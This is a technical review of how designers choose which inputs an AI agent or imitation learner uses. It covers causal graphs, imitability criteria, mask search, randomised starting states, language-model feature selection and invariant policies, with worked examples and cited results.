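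The result applies to soluble graphs, meaning those where one can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing the rules used for earlier ones. This condition always holds for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, and it also holds for some agents that forget some of this.

The proof doesn't cover whether an agent needs to remember its own past decisions. For example, if an agent makes two choices and the reward depends only on those choices, the ordinary test keeps the link from the first to the second. But the agent can fix its first choice in advance, so it doesn't need to observe that choice when making the second.

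Lee and Bareinboim found other inputs that pass the ordinary test but are useless to the best policy. For example, two robots that share a corridor might both see a light that is randomly red or green, and use it to decide which robot goes first. If they do at least as well when the light is green as when it is red, they can both act as if it were always green and do no worse without seeing it.

Input restrictions can make a graph insoluble by stopping an agent from remembering something it saw earlier. Carey and colleagues studied these cases. In their simplest example, the first decision-maker sees a coin, and the second must name the coin's side after seeing only the first one's action. An agent's own past action is material here because it can serve as a message. The second decision-maker can earn 1 if they see it, but only 0.5 if they don't.

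For insoluble graphs, Lee and Bareinboim's test is sound, but nobody has proved it complete. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary. If no observation meets that condition and every observation passes the ordinary test, then any of them can be material. They couldn't prove that the other conditions are necessary.

One obstacle is that an agent can pass information from one decision to another. In one of Carey and colleagues' examples, a variable is an input to two decisions but not to a third. The agent encodes the variable in its actions at the first two decisions, then combines those actions to recover it exactly at the third, with no loss of reward. A designer who wants to keep a variable from influencing a decision therefore has to check the inputs to the agent's other decisions too.

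### What the graph leaves open

The graph tests show whether an input could matter, but not how much, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A requisite input might be worth half the reward, like the coin, or nothing, like the opinion of the nurse who is right 80% of the time. Calculating an input's value requires the probabilities and the rewards.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for designers who don't yet know the rewards. It examines the largest factor by which extra information could increase the best policy's expected reward, across all possible non-negative rewards. In one example, a buyer can't tell whether a used car is good or bad, and both are equally likely. An inspection can at most double the buyer's expected reward. It does so if buying a good car and refusing a bad one are worth the same and mistakes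 earn nothing.

A bound like this is useful when a restriction, such as a privacy rule, is set before the objective is known. If the bound is close to 1, withholding the information can't reduce performance much, whatever the objective is. If it is large, the actual loss could still be small, because the bound assumes the worst case. Berker and colleagues also show that the bound is hard to compute. Even for an agent that remembers everything, finding the value of perfect information is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem becomes tractable if the agent can confuse only a limited number of situations with each other at any point.

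All these results assume that the graph is right, and one missing arrow can reverse the answer. Suppose the lab staff look at each patient and choose the ink based on their own diagnosis. The graph should then have an arrow from disease to colour. If the staff are right 95% of the time, independently of the test, seeing the colour raises a doctor's accuracy by 5 percentage points, even if the doctor also sees the test result. A designer using the old graph would remove the colour as useless. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know part of the graph because they built the agent and chose its objective. That helps with the arrows into the decision, but not with those between the disease, the test and the ink.

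The graph also has to describe the policy in use. In a graph of the expert's recorded drives, the dashboard light is a requisite input if the pedestrian detector is noisy, but that graph no longer applies once the imitator is driving.

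## Which inputs should an imitator use when the expert saw more?

The dashboard light misled an imitator that could see everything the expert used, but an imitator can also fail because the expert saw something it can't. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film highway traffic from above. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. It also doesn't record how well anyone drove, so a learner can't calculate a policy's reward, however much footage it has.

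In their simplest model, the traffic and the tail light are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and always earns 1. A learner that sees only the traffic finds that the driver chose each action half the time, whatever the traffic. If it copies those frequencies perfectly, it earns 0.5 on average.

### When can a learner match the expert?

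Without a recorded reward, a learner can still aim to do as well as the expert. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy, using only the permitted inputs, that gives the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every environment that fits the causal graph. If Y is the reward, the policy π must satisfy

P(y | do(π)) = P(y),

where do(π) means that π chooses the actions instead of the expert.

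An imitator that matches the expert also copies the expert's mistakes. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver loses 10% of the achievable reward through operating errors, and a perfect copy loses the same 10%. A learner that knows roughly what the reward is, for instance that more distance from the car in front is better, can avoid those errors.

Zhang and colleagues prove that copying works if the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden confounder affects that action. Copying here means choosing each action as often as the expert did in the same circumstances. In causal confusion, the learner sees all the direct causes but doesn't know which of its inputs are the causes.

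If some direct causes are missing, the learner needs a retained set S that meets the π-backdoor criterion:

S d-separates the action A from the reward Y in the graph without the arrows out of A.

Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effects, so any connection that remains comes from something else, such as a common cause. If S blocks every such connection, the learner can use the policy P(a | s), which is how often the expert chose a when the retained inputs had the values s. Adding up over all actions and input values gives

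P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | do(a), s) P(a | s) P(s) = Σ P(y | a, s) P(a, s) = P(y).

The middle step uses the criterion, which implies that among cases with the same s, the reward has the same distribution whether we see the expert choose an action or make that action happen. Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no permitted set meets the criterion, no policy can guarantee a match from the graph and recordings of this kind. This criterion differs from the test for requisite observations, which finds the inputs that could help the best policy.

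An imitator can match an expert who saw more if it sees what caused the variable it is missing. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner with cameras but no microphone. In the paper's model, the cars in front, behind and to the side determine when a horn sounds. A learner that sees all of them can infer what the driver heard and earn the full reward of 1. Without the side cameras, every policy earns 0.5.

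### An extra input that spoils the copy

A set can also pass if the missing variable affects the reward only through the expert's action. Suppose this is true of the tail light. Zhang and colleagues then add another variable to the footage, whether the car on the left is braking. That car's driver reacts to the same tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward:

action ← tail light → left car brakes ← weather → reward.

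The left car's braking is a collider, so this path opens only if the learner uses the braking as an input, and the set of inputs then fails the criterion.

Suppose the tail light is on half the time and the weather is bad half the time, independently. The expert brakes whenever the light is on, and the left car brakes if the light is on or the weather is bad. Braking in bad weather causes a skid, so the expert skids 25% of the time. A learner that ignores the left car brakes at random half the time, so it also skids 25% of the time.

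A learner that watches the left car finds that the expert brakes two thirds of the time when that car brakes, and never when it doesn't. The left car always brakes in bad weather, so this learner brakes in two thirds of those cases and skids in 33% of all cases. Watching the left car raises the accuracy of the best guess about the expert's action from 50% to 75%, but it makes the policy worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested their graph on a modified version of highD, a dataset of drone recordings. They trained one imitator on the front car's speed alone and another on both that speed and the left car's braking. The L1 distance between the imitator's reward distribution and the expert's, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.0018 for the first imitator and 0.2937 for the second.

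Designers need to test only one set of inputs, which contains every permitted input from which a directed path leads to the action or the reward. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) proves that if this set fails, every other set of permitted inputs fails too. In the highway graph, no arrow leaves the left car's braking, so the set excludes it.

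If the set fails, the recorded variables may still include a surrogate, which carries all of the action's influence on the reward. For example, if a shop's prices affect its profit only through its sales, a learner can look for a pricing policy that reproduces the expert's sales. Suppose the shop would sell out in 80% of weeks at a low price and 40% at a high one. If the expert sold out in 70% of weeks, the learner can match that by charging the low price in 75% of weeks. If the expert sold out in 90% of weeks, no mix of the two prices could match that.

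This method also requires the learner to work out the effect of each price from the recordings, which hidden confounders can prevent. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a task in which one variable was an image of a handwritten digit. Their imitator's L1 distance was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for one that copied only how often the expert took each action.

### Several actions in sequence

When an imitator acts more than once, its early mistakes change what it sees later. Kumor and colleagues study a graph that fits this hypothetical story. Each patient has one of two strains of an infection, depending on where they have travelled. The first doctor asks about travel, which nobody records, and chooses a drug to relieve the symptoms. A lab result showing the strain then arrives before the second decision. The second doctor reads the first drug on the patient's chart and gives the cure for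 the corresponding strain, and every patient recovers.

The imitator has no data on where patients have travelled, so its first choice of drug is a guess. In the recordings, the chart and the lab result both predict the second drug perfectly. But if the imitator relies on the chart, it repeats its own first guess and cures only half the patients. If it relies on the lab result, it cures everyone, even though the expert never looked at the lab result.

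The sequential π-backdoor criterion takes this into account by giving each action its own retained set. To test an action, one redraws the graph so that every later action depends on the imitator's inputs instead of the expert's. The action passes if one of two conditions holds:

- its retained set d-separates it from the reward, once the arrows out of it are deleted;
- no directed path leads from it to the reward.

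If the second decision uses only the lab result, the first drug no longer affects recovery, so the first action passes by the second condition and needs no inputs. If the second decision uses the chart instead, the first drug still affects recovery, and the unrecorded travel history also connects the two. The imitator sees nothing when choosing the first drug that could block this connection, so the first action fails. If the lab result arrived only after the second decision, no choice of input sets would pass.

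Bareinboim and colleagues call this test the imitation backdoor condition and distinguish it from the older sequential backdoor, which analysts use to determine when they can estimate the effect of a sequence of actions. Their worked example has two actions and two observed variables, Z and W, and Z affects the reward.

Using no inputs for the first action and Z for the second passes the imitation test but fails the older test. Using Z for the first action and W for the second passes the older test but fails the imitation test. W is a collider between Z and a hidden cause of the second action, so using W alone opens a path to the reward. An analyst who has the full history of Z, W and the first action can correct for this, but an imitator that sees only W when it acts can't.

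The inputs kept for a later action affect which inputs work for earlier ones, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable sets of inputs in polynomial time, if any exist. It works backwards from the reward, choosing inputs for later actions that cut off as many earlier variables as possible from the reward. In the infection example, the lab result cuts off both the first drug and the chart. Kumor and colleagues prove that if the algorithm can't find a suitable set for every action, it is impossible to guarantee that the imitator will match the expert.

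They compared this method with two simpler rules. One uses every available variable, and the other uses only the expert's inputs that the imitator can also see. For each of four graphs with two actions, they drew 10,000 random models and measured the average gap between the expert's reward and the imitator's.

| Graph | Inputs chosen by the criterion | Expert's visible inputs | All available inputs |
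|---|---|---|---|
| One available input is misleading | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| An input the expert didn't use is needed | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| The second action can make up for the first | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Matching the expert is impossible | Reports this | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Each simple rule fails on at least one graph that the criterion handles. The average gaps are small, probably because the variables the imitator can't see rarely reduce its performance as much in random models as they do in the infection example. Kumor and colleagues also used highD data to build a model designed to make this effect large. In that model, the criterion's imitator came close to the expert's reward, while the other two did not.

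### Information the expert sometimes ignores

An ordinary causal graph shows that an expert driver reacts to the speed limit, but not that the driver ignores it in heavy traffic. Jamshidi and colleagues call this exception a context-specific independence, and they label the arrow from speed limit to action with the conditions under which it disappears. A learner that can't see the speed limit can still match the expert in heavy traffic, but not on an open road.

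To match the expert overall, the learner needs a retained set that works in each context, though the set can differ between contexts. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient if the variables that define the contexts have no direct causes except each other. The labels make some otherwise impossible tasks possible, but the test becomes NP-hard in general, while one d-separation check is enough without them.

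Contexts can also help with surrogates. In another example from the paper, a company usually adjusts its prices to demand, which nobody records, so the effect of price on sales is hard to estimate. In a recession it sets prices without regard to demand, so the effect can be estimated from the records of those periods. In a simulation of a more complex version, the paper's method earned 1.358 on average, compared with 1.367 for the expert and about 1.19 for two simpler kinds of copying.

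### What if the graph is wrong?

All these guarantees depend on a correct graph, which Kumor and colleagues say the designers must supply. Suppose the designers of the highway imitator didn't realise that weather affects both the left car and the reward. In their graph, the left car's braking would look harmless, so they might keep it as an input and get the imitator with an error of 0.2937. They couldn't detect the mistake from the recordings, which contain neither the weather nor the reward.

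Designers who are unsure about an arrow can include it. Deleting an arrow never opens a path, so a set that passes with the doubtful arrow also passes without it. But if they include too many arrows, no set passes, even for tasks where the imitator could have copied the expert.

A wrong choice of inputs can also go unnoticed in testing. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained four algorithms to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a windy maze, each with and without a compass that the wind disturbed. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the imitators did not observe this directly. When the wind matched the demonstrations, the imitators performed about equally well with and without the compass, and the compass sometimes helped. When the wind changed, all four imitators with the compass failed every time. In the smaller maze, those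 without it succeeded in 74% to 91% of attempts, compared with 88% for the expert.

This result is stronger evidence about distribution shift than about imitability. The highway imitator failed without any change in the weather, while the compass did harm only after the wind changed. Tagor and colleagues also acknowledge that the hidden direction breaks the full condition for imitability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that leaving out the compass will match the expert. Choosing the right inputs also wasn't enough by itself. In the larger maze, success without the compass ranged from 7% to 59%, depending on the algorithm.

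Some methods replace the full graph with other assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline pricing as an example. The experts who set profit margins know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. The final price also depends on fluctuating costs that the experts don't know about. An imitator can use past prices to infer the season, but recent prices also reflect the cost fluctuations, and plain copying would reproduce those fluctuations too.

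Shao and colleagues therefore use history from at least k steps ago, by which time the fluctuations are unrelated to today's. They look for a policy whose errors average zero given that older history:

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the history up to time t. This requires the fluctuations to add to the expert's intended action and to fade within k steps, and designers must know k or an upper limit for it. If k is large, the older history says little about the present and the estimate becomes less reliable. The method doesn't promise to match the expert, but it came closer than earlier causal methods in simulations.

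When the expert is a program, designers can change what it sees instead of changing the imitator's inputs. Engineers often train robots to copy a program that knows the full state of a simulation. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) points out that two states can look identical to the robot but require different actions. For robots that search for objects, *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares a fully informed planner with one that has to search room by room under uncertainty. The searching planner's demonstrations depend less on information that the robot will never have.

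## How can experiments show which inputs to keep?

The tests in the last two sections need a correct causal graph, which designers often don't have. They could try to infer it from the expert's recordings, but de Haan and colleagues show how this can fail in MountainCar. In their graph, an input should count as a cause of the expert's action if it still helps to predict that action once we know the previous observation and action. The two true causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, while the misleading input added 0.027. The expert relies on the car's position and speed, but these follow from the previous position, speed and action, so they add almost no new information.

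An experiment can separate inputs that cause the expert's actions from inputs that only correlate with them. The most direct experiment would change a single input, such as the dashboard light, and observe whether the expert reacts. This is rarely practical, so researchers vary something easier, such as the imitator's inputs or the expert's starting situation.

### Searching for the right mask

De Haan and colleagues start by training their single network that can represent every restricted policy. For each training example they draw a mask G at random, and the network predicts the expert's action as

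f([X⊙G, G]),

where X⊙G is the masked observation and the square brackets join it to the mask.

The next step is to find a good mask by running these policies:

1. Give every input a score of zero, which makes all masks equally likely.
2. Draw a mask, switching on inputs with higher scores more often.
3. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the total reward.
4. Fit a linear regression to all the results so far. It predicts the reward by adding up one number for each input that is on, and these numbers become the new scores.
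5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the inputs with positive scores.

The regression makes the search practical because it estimates one number per input and a constant, instead of a separate value for every mask. For the 30 inputs from Pong, that is 31 numbers.

To see how the scores work, suppose the imitator in the braking car example loses one point for each wrong step on the 100-step drive. It can use the noisy pedestrian detector, the dashboard light, both or neither. With neither, it always brakes, because the expert braked in 51 of the 100 steps.

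| Inputs switched on | Wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Detector | 5 |
| Light | 51 |
| Detector and light | 51 |
| Neither | 49 |

If the search tries all four masks equally often, the average reward is −28 with the detector and −50 without it, so the detector scores +22. The light scores −24, because the average is −51 with it and −27 without it. The search keeps the detector and drops the light, although the light predicts the expert's recorded actions better.

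Adding up separate scores can mislead when the value of one input depends on another. In the CARLA driving results from Wen and colleagues, earlier camera frames lowered the score by 9.7 points when the policy also saw its speed, but raised it by 16.5 when it didn't. The average effect is +3.4 points, so a search that sampled all four masks evenly would keep both the earlier frames and the speed, although the policy drives better with the speed alone. Step 2 reduces this risk because speed scores highly, so later episodes mostly include it, and in those episodes the earlier frames make driving worse.

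### What the search found

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the true causes and excluded the previous action within tens of episodes. Adversarial imitation needed far more episodes on Hopper. The same network did worse when it used every input, so choosing a mask improved performance beyond any gain from training with random masks.

The Atari games required an extra step, because a single pixel doesn't correspond to anything the expert cares about. De Haan and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a few numbers and rebuilds the frame from them, with a penalty that encourages each number to describe a separate feature. The compression reduced performance somewhat, but the mask search on compressed frames still did as well on Pong and UpNDown as an imitator that was never given the previous action, and it improved on plain imitation in Enduro.

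One experiment in Pong examined what the search had dropped by replacing the dropped numbers with random values and rebuilding the frames. The symbol for the previous action changed, but the ball and paddles stayed the same. With a random mask of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too.

The search can also use an expert instead of a reward. It runs the policies for different masks together to collect situations, and asks the expert what to do in those where the policies disagree most. A mask scores well if its policy agrees with the expert's answers. On MountainCar and Hopper this beat DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the imitator has reached and retrains on the answers. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

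But expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. Behavioural cloning relies on the dashboard light because of the same weakness, although with queries the expert at least judges situations that the imitator gets into.

The search also depends on how the inputs are divided. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by rotating the three inputs, so that each number mixed position, speed and previous action. No mask could then remove the previous action without removing part of the other two. After 30 episodes of running policies, the reward was −137 with separate inputs and −145 with mixed ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −140 and −165, respectively.

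### Varying only the starting state

Running policies to see which fail may be dangerous outside a simulator, and some tasks have no recorded reward. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither a reward nor extra answers from the expert. The researchers set each demonstration's starting state at random, then let the expert act as usual.

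Their test looks for a link between each input and the expert through the starting state. It keeps an input if some state variable, such as the angle of a pole, meets two conditions:

- the input's first value depends on that variable;
- at least one of the expert's actions in the next H steps also depends on it.

If no state variable meets both conditions, the researchers remove the input. They measure dependence with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that can detect both linear and non-linear relationships.

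The start of a demonstration differs from later moments, when almost all variables correlate because they share a past. Suppose evening drives begin in heavier traffic and with the headlight icon lit. The icon then correlates with the traffic, which affects how the expert drives, so the test would keep the icon. If the experimenters randomize the starting traffic, the icon no longer correlates with it and the test drops the icon.

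Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the test almost surely keeps every input the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert's way of reacting stays the same over time, that the expert uses only inputs that reflect the system's underlying state and reacts to them within H steps, and that some technical conditions on the probabilities hold. A second theorem shows that the test with randomised starts also drops every input it correctly drops without them. In cases like the headlight icon, only the randomised version drops the input.

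The guarantee holds in only one direction, because the test can still keep an input that the expert ignores. Suppose the dashboard also has a lamp that lights up when a sensor detects a pedestrian, but the expert looks only at the road. The lamp and the expert's braking both depend on whether there is a pedestrian at the start, so the test keeps the lamp. An imitator could learn to rely on the lamp and fail when the sensor breaks.

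Pfrommer and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the expert balances a pole on a moving cart, and a coloured square in the corner of the image shows the last force applied. In Reacher, the expert moves a two-jointed arm to a target, and the position of a red dot shows the last two torques. They used 1,000 expert demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher and compressed the images with an autoencoder.

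In CartPole, the test dropped only the number that described the coloured square. This was a favourable case because there is no previous action at the first step, so the simulation showed a random one. On both tasks, the masked imitator did much better than plain behavioural cloning and nearly as well as an imitator for which the researchers had covered the corner of the image by hand. They attribute the remaining gap on Reacher to the autoencoder, which probably didn't fully separate the dot from the rest of the image.

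### Masking a robot's image features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that mask search does not need separated variables. They applied the search directly to the features of ACT, a widely used imitation method that predicts a sequence of actions at once. A search that needs separated variables is hard to use on modern robots, whose image networks produce thousands of features with no clear individual meaning.

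In their simulation, a two-armed robot picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. Six other cubes lie in the same places in every demonstration, and the researchers removed them for the test. They trained ACT with random masks on its image features, then ran 50 episodes to choose a mask. The table shows each policy's success rate without the extra cubes, averaged over three training runs.

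| Policy | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACT | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| ACT trained with one to six extra cubes, varied at random | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Masked ACT, mask from the search | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Masked ACT, random mask | 91% | 82% | 48% |
| Masked ACT, every feature on | 10% | 8% | 2% |

With the six cubes still in place, ordinary ACT succeeded 89% of the time and the policy with the searched mask 96%. Training on varied scenes did slightly better than the search in the test, but it required more varied demonstrations and depended on the choice of scenes, with success at 34% when the varied scenes always contained six extra cubes.

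These improvements are large, but they don't show that the search found the causes of the expert's actions. The image network produces 153,600 features, and 50 results are too few to determine a separate score for each. A random mask also accounts for part of the gain. The 2% result is weak evidence of harm from extra inputs, because training with random masks almost never switches every feature on. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the poor result.

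The setting of the 50 episodes also matters, but the paper's description of the algorithm doesn't specify it. If the extra cubes are present, a policy that relies on them can still get a high reward, so the rewards give little reason to drop the cubes from the policy's inputs. If the cubes are absent, the search benefits from trial runs in the test conditions, which ordinary ACT did not have.

The theoretical argument is also limited. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule connecting the true causes to the expert's action is well defined even if the inputs influence each other. That doesn't help if a single feature mixes the red cube with a distracting one, because a mask must keep or drop the whole feature. De Haan and colleagues created the same problem in MountainCar by rotating its inputs.

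### Asking a person or a language model

People often know which things matter for a task without running an experiment. For example, they know that the colour of the table is irrelevant when a robot is fetching a piece of fruit. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use a language model to supply this knowledge. Software first turns the image into a list of named objects and their locations. The language model then picks out the relevant objects, and an image editor blanks out everything else before the imitator learns from the demonstrations. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which builds on this method, gives an example in which the language model is asked "What features in the scene matter for the task" of throwing away a can.

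Peng and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. Some task descriptions were vague, such as "something to drink water out of". Other tasks involved obstacles. For example, a robot that had to sweep a block without touching a pan needed to see both. GPT-4 judged each object type and colour separately, and 18 people also chose the features by hand. Policies based on GPT-4's choices performed about as well as those based on the people's choices, and using GPT-4 saved a lot of human time. Both sets of policies did better than imitators that received the whole image and an encoded instruction.

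The policies that used GPT-4's choices also performed better when the researchers changed the objects' colours or added a distracting object. This held even when the policies received the original image alongside the edited one. Highlighting the relevant objects may therefore provide much of the benefit, even if nothing is removed from the input.

Using the method, a real four-legged robot learned to fetch fruit and throw away drinks from one demonstration of each task. Most failures happened because the software found an object but couldn't describe it properly. The method assumes that each relevant feature has a name and a visible outline, so it is difficult to apply to features like the distance between two objects.

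A language model can also pick the wrong variables. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies how much this matters for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a person and a laptop. Nineteen numbers describe the arm's situation, and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" determine which of them are relevant. The researchers used masks, which mark the numbers judged relevant, to learn a reward function that then selects the arm's path, instead of learning a policy directly.

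They compared a hard mask, which sets irrelevant numbers to zero, with a soft one, which adds a penalty during training:

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

Here mⱼ is 1 if the language model labels number j relevant and 0 otherwise, r is the learned reward, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the situation s with random noise added to number j. The penalty discourages the reward from depending on numbers labeled irrelevant, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh it.

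With correct masks, both versions beat a reward function that used the instruction without a mask. With the language model's masks, the hard version did poorly, especially with many demonstrations, but the soft version still worked well. The unmasked method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the soft version.

Clear instructions helped the language model choose which numbers to keep. On six simple preferences, it kept every relevant number when the instruction was clear, and 79% of the numbers it kept were relevant. When the instruction was just "Stay away" or "Table", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and only 53% of those it kept were relevant. Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path helped it work out what the person meant and raised that share from 53% to 71%.

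### Painting objects out of the picture

Newer systems remove objects from the input of an already trained robot policy. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Given an instruction such as "put spoon on towel", it leaves the spoon, the towel and the robot untouched and paints over other objects from a list of likely distractors, such as forks and spatulas. With 18 similar-looking distractors on the table, this raised the success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%.

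Success was only 56.5% when the system filled the gaps with a plain average colour instead of realistic background. This policy had not trained with random masks, so it had not learned what a missing input looks like, and the unnatural patch was a new distraction. Without the step that double-checks which object is the target, success was 65.0%, because the system sometimes painted over the target spoon.

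On a different task, putting a carrot on a plate, the policy consistently did worse when clutter was filtered out of the image. Song and colleagues suggest that moderate clutter resembled the scenes in the policy's training data and gave it useful visual reference points. An object that is irrelevant to the task can therefore still help a particular policy.

*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to choose the relevant objects. In simulation, extra bowls reduced a robot policy's success rate from 85% to 50%, and painting out the irrelevant ones raised it to 69%. On a real robot that had to pick up a particular toy fruit, the policy succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts with this filtering and 2 of 40 without it.

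Liao and colleagues also combine the vision-language model's choices with trial and error. When a conventional planner or controller fails, the system gives the model its previous selection of objects and prompts it to choose again. A real robot pushing objects across a table reached 80% success this way, with successes spread over three rounds. They take this spread as a sign that the first selection sometimes left out objects that mattered. Keeping only the objects nearest the goal worked less well, since a more distant object can block the way.

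### Choosing between the methods

The methods need different things, and they fail in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mask search using reward | A total reward for each episode, a safe place to run bad policies, and separated variables | Inputs interact, or the search episodes never expose the misleading input |
| Mask search using an expert | An expert who will judge new situations, and separated variables | Agreement with the expert doesn't lead to reward |
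| Random starting states | New demonstrations, control over the starting state and a record of it, and separated variables | It keeps inputs that reflect the same facts the expert reacts to |
| Selection by a person or language model | Features that have names, and software that can find them | It drops something useful, or the misleading input has no name |

The last failure matters for imitators that copy the expert's previous action. Two successive camera frames can reveal that action even if every object in them is relevant, so a language model has nothing to remove. Mask search could find the problem only if some feature captures the previous action separately.

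It is also unclear how well a method that works in one case will work in others. Tagor and colleagues describe mask search and similar methods as heuristic or specific to one environment. Guo and colleagues write that each kind of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another kind. The more general remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do, as DAgger does, but that takes a lot of the expert's time.

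Designers who have named objects and a simulator could get a short list of inputs from a language model and then test it with mask search. With 20 named objects, the regression has 21 numbers to estimate, which is realistic with tens of episodes. Those episodes would still need to include the changes designers expect in use, such as a table without the extra cubes.

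## Do inputs chosen for stability across environments generalise better?

Mask search and random starting states both require new experiments. Designers who only have existing records can sometimes compare environments instead, such as different hospitals or countries. An input that predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment may keep doing so in a new one, so designers can consider removing inputs whose link to the outcome varies.

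Jonas Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a method, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. It tests every subset of the inputs and accepts a subset if the outcome, given those inputs, has the same distribution in every environment. It keeps only the inputs common to all accepted subsets. If the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, and there are no hidden confounders, the full set of direct causes passes the test, so every input the method keeps must be a direct cause.

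The method often keeps no inputs. If two inputs carry almost the same information, a subset containing either one may pass, so neither is in every accepted subset. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) adds that the result is often empty when the environments are too similar or a hidden variable affects the outcome.

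They also show why causes aren't the only stable inputs. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new population from the cancer's causes and two kinds of symptom. One kind looks different in people with a different skin tone, so its link to cancer shifts. The other kind's link may stay the same, and if it does, using that kind alongside the causes is just as safe as using the causes alone and can improve the predictions.

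### A stable set of inputs for a policy

Saengkyongam and colleagues extend the idea from predictions to policies. In their setting, the reward R depends on the observed inputs X, some hidden variables U and the action. The environment can change how X and U arise, but not how the reward depends on them. A retained set S is invariant if, under a policy that uses only S,

P(R | X_S) is the same in every environment.

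A causal graph can represent the environment as a node with arrows to every variable the environment directly changes. A set of inputs S is invariant if it d-separates this node from the reward when the action depends only on S.

Their example with two observed variables and a hidden one, introduced earlier, can be told as a story about two drugs. An unrecorded gene U makes drug A work better and drug B work worse. The doctor can see a lab marker X₁, which reflects the gene, and the patient's blood pressure X₂, which has nothing to do with the gene. The environment is the hospital, and hospitals use different test kits for the marker:

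X₁ = γU + noise, where γ depends on the hospital.

Suppose the reward is X₂ + U with drug A and −(X₂ + U) with drug B, plus noise. Suppose also that U, X₂ and the noise in the marker are independent standard normal variables. At a training hospital with γ = 1, the best estimate of the gene is half the marker, so the best policy gives drug A whenever X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. The table compares that policy's average reward at other hospitals with that of a policy that gives drug A whenever X₂ is positive.

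| γ at the new hospital | Policy with marker and blood pressure | Policy with blood pressure only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Blood pressure alone is an invariant set. The marker is a collider between the hospital and the gene, so the path hospital → marker ← gene → reward is blocked unless the set includes the marker.

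An input can depend on a hidden variable and still be safe. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a second example with a third input, which also depends on U but in the same way in every environment. That input can join X₂ in an invariant set. The marker is excluded because its relationship to the gene changes between environments.

### The worst-case guarantee

Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its expected reward in the worst environment. They prove two results about the invariant policy that has the highest reward in the training environments.

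In every environment, this policy does at least as well as always choosing the same action. The policy that uses the marker can do worse. At a hospital with γ = −3, it would earn −0.21, while giving everyone the same drug would earn 0.

The second is that no policy of any kind has a better worst case. This result needs several assumptions:

- The environment affects the reward only through the inputs and the hidden variables.
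- At least one invariant set exists, and any set that is stable across the training environments is also stable in new ones.
- Every combination of input values can occur in every environment.
- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly.
- For each environment there is another possible one, with the same distribution of observed inputs, in which the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables.

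Under the last assumption, using the marker can't improve the worst-case reward. In the drug example, the assumption is that a hospital with γ = 0 is possible. The marker is pure noise there, so no policy can earn more than 0.80, and the blood-pressure policy earns 0.80 everywhere. But if γ is above 0.25 at every hospital where the policy will be used, the assumption fails and dropping the marker only lowers the reward.

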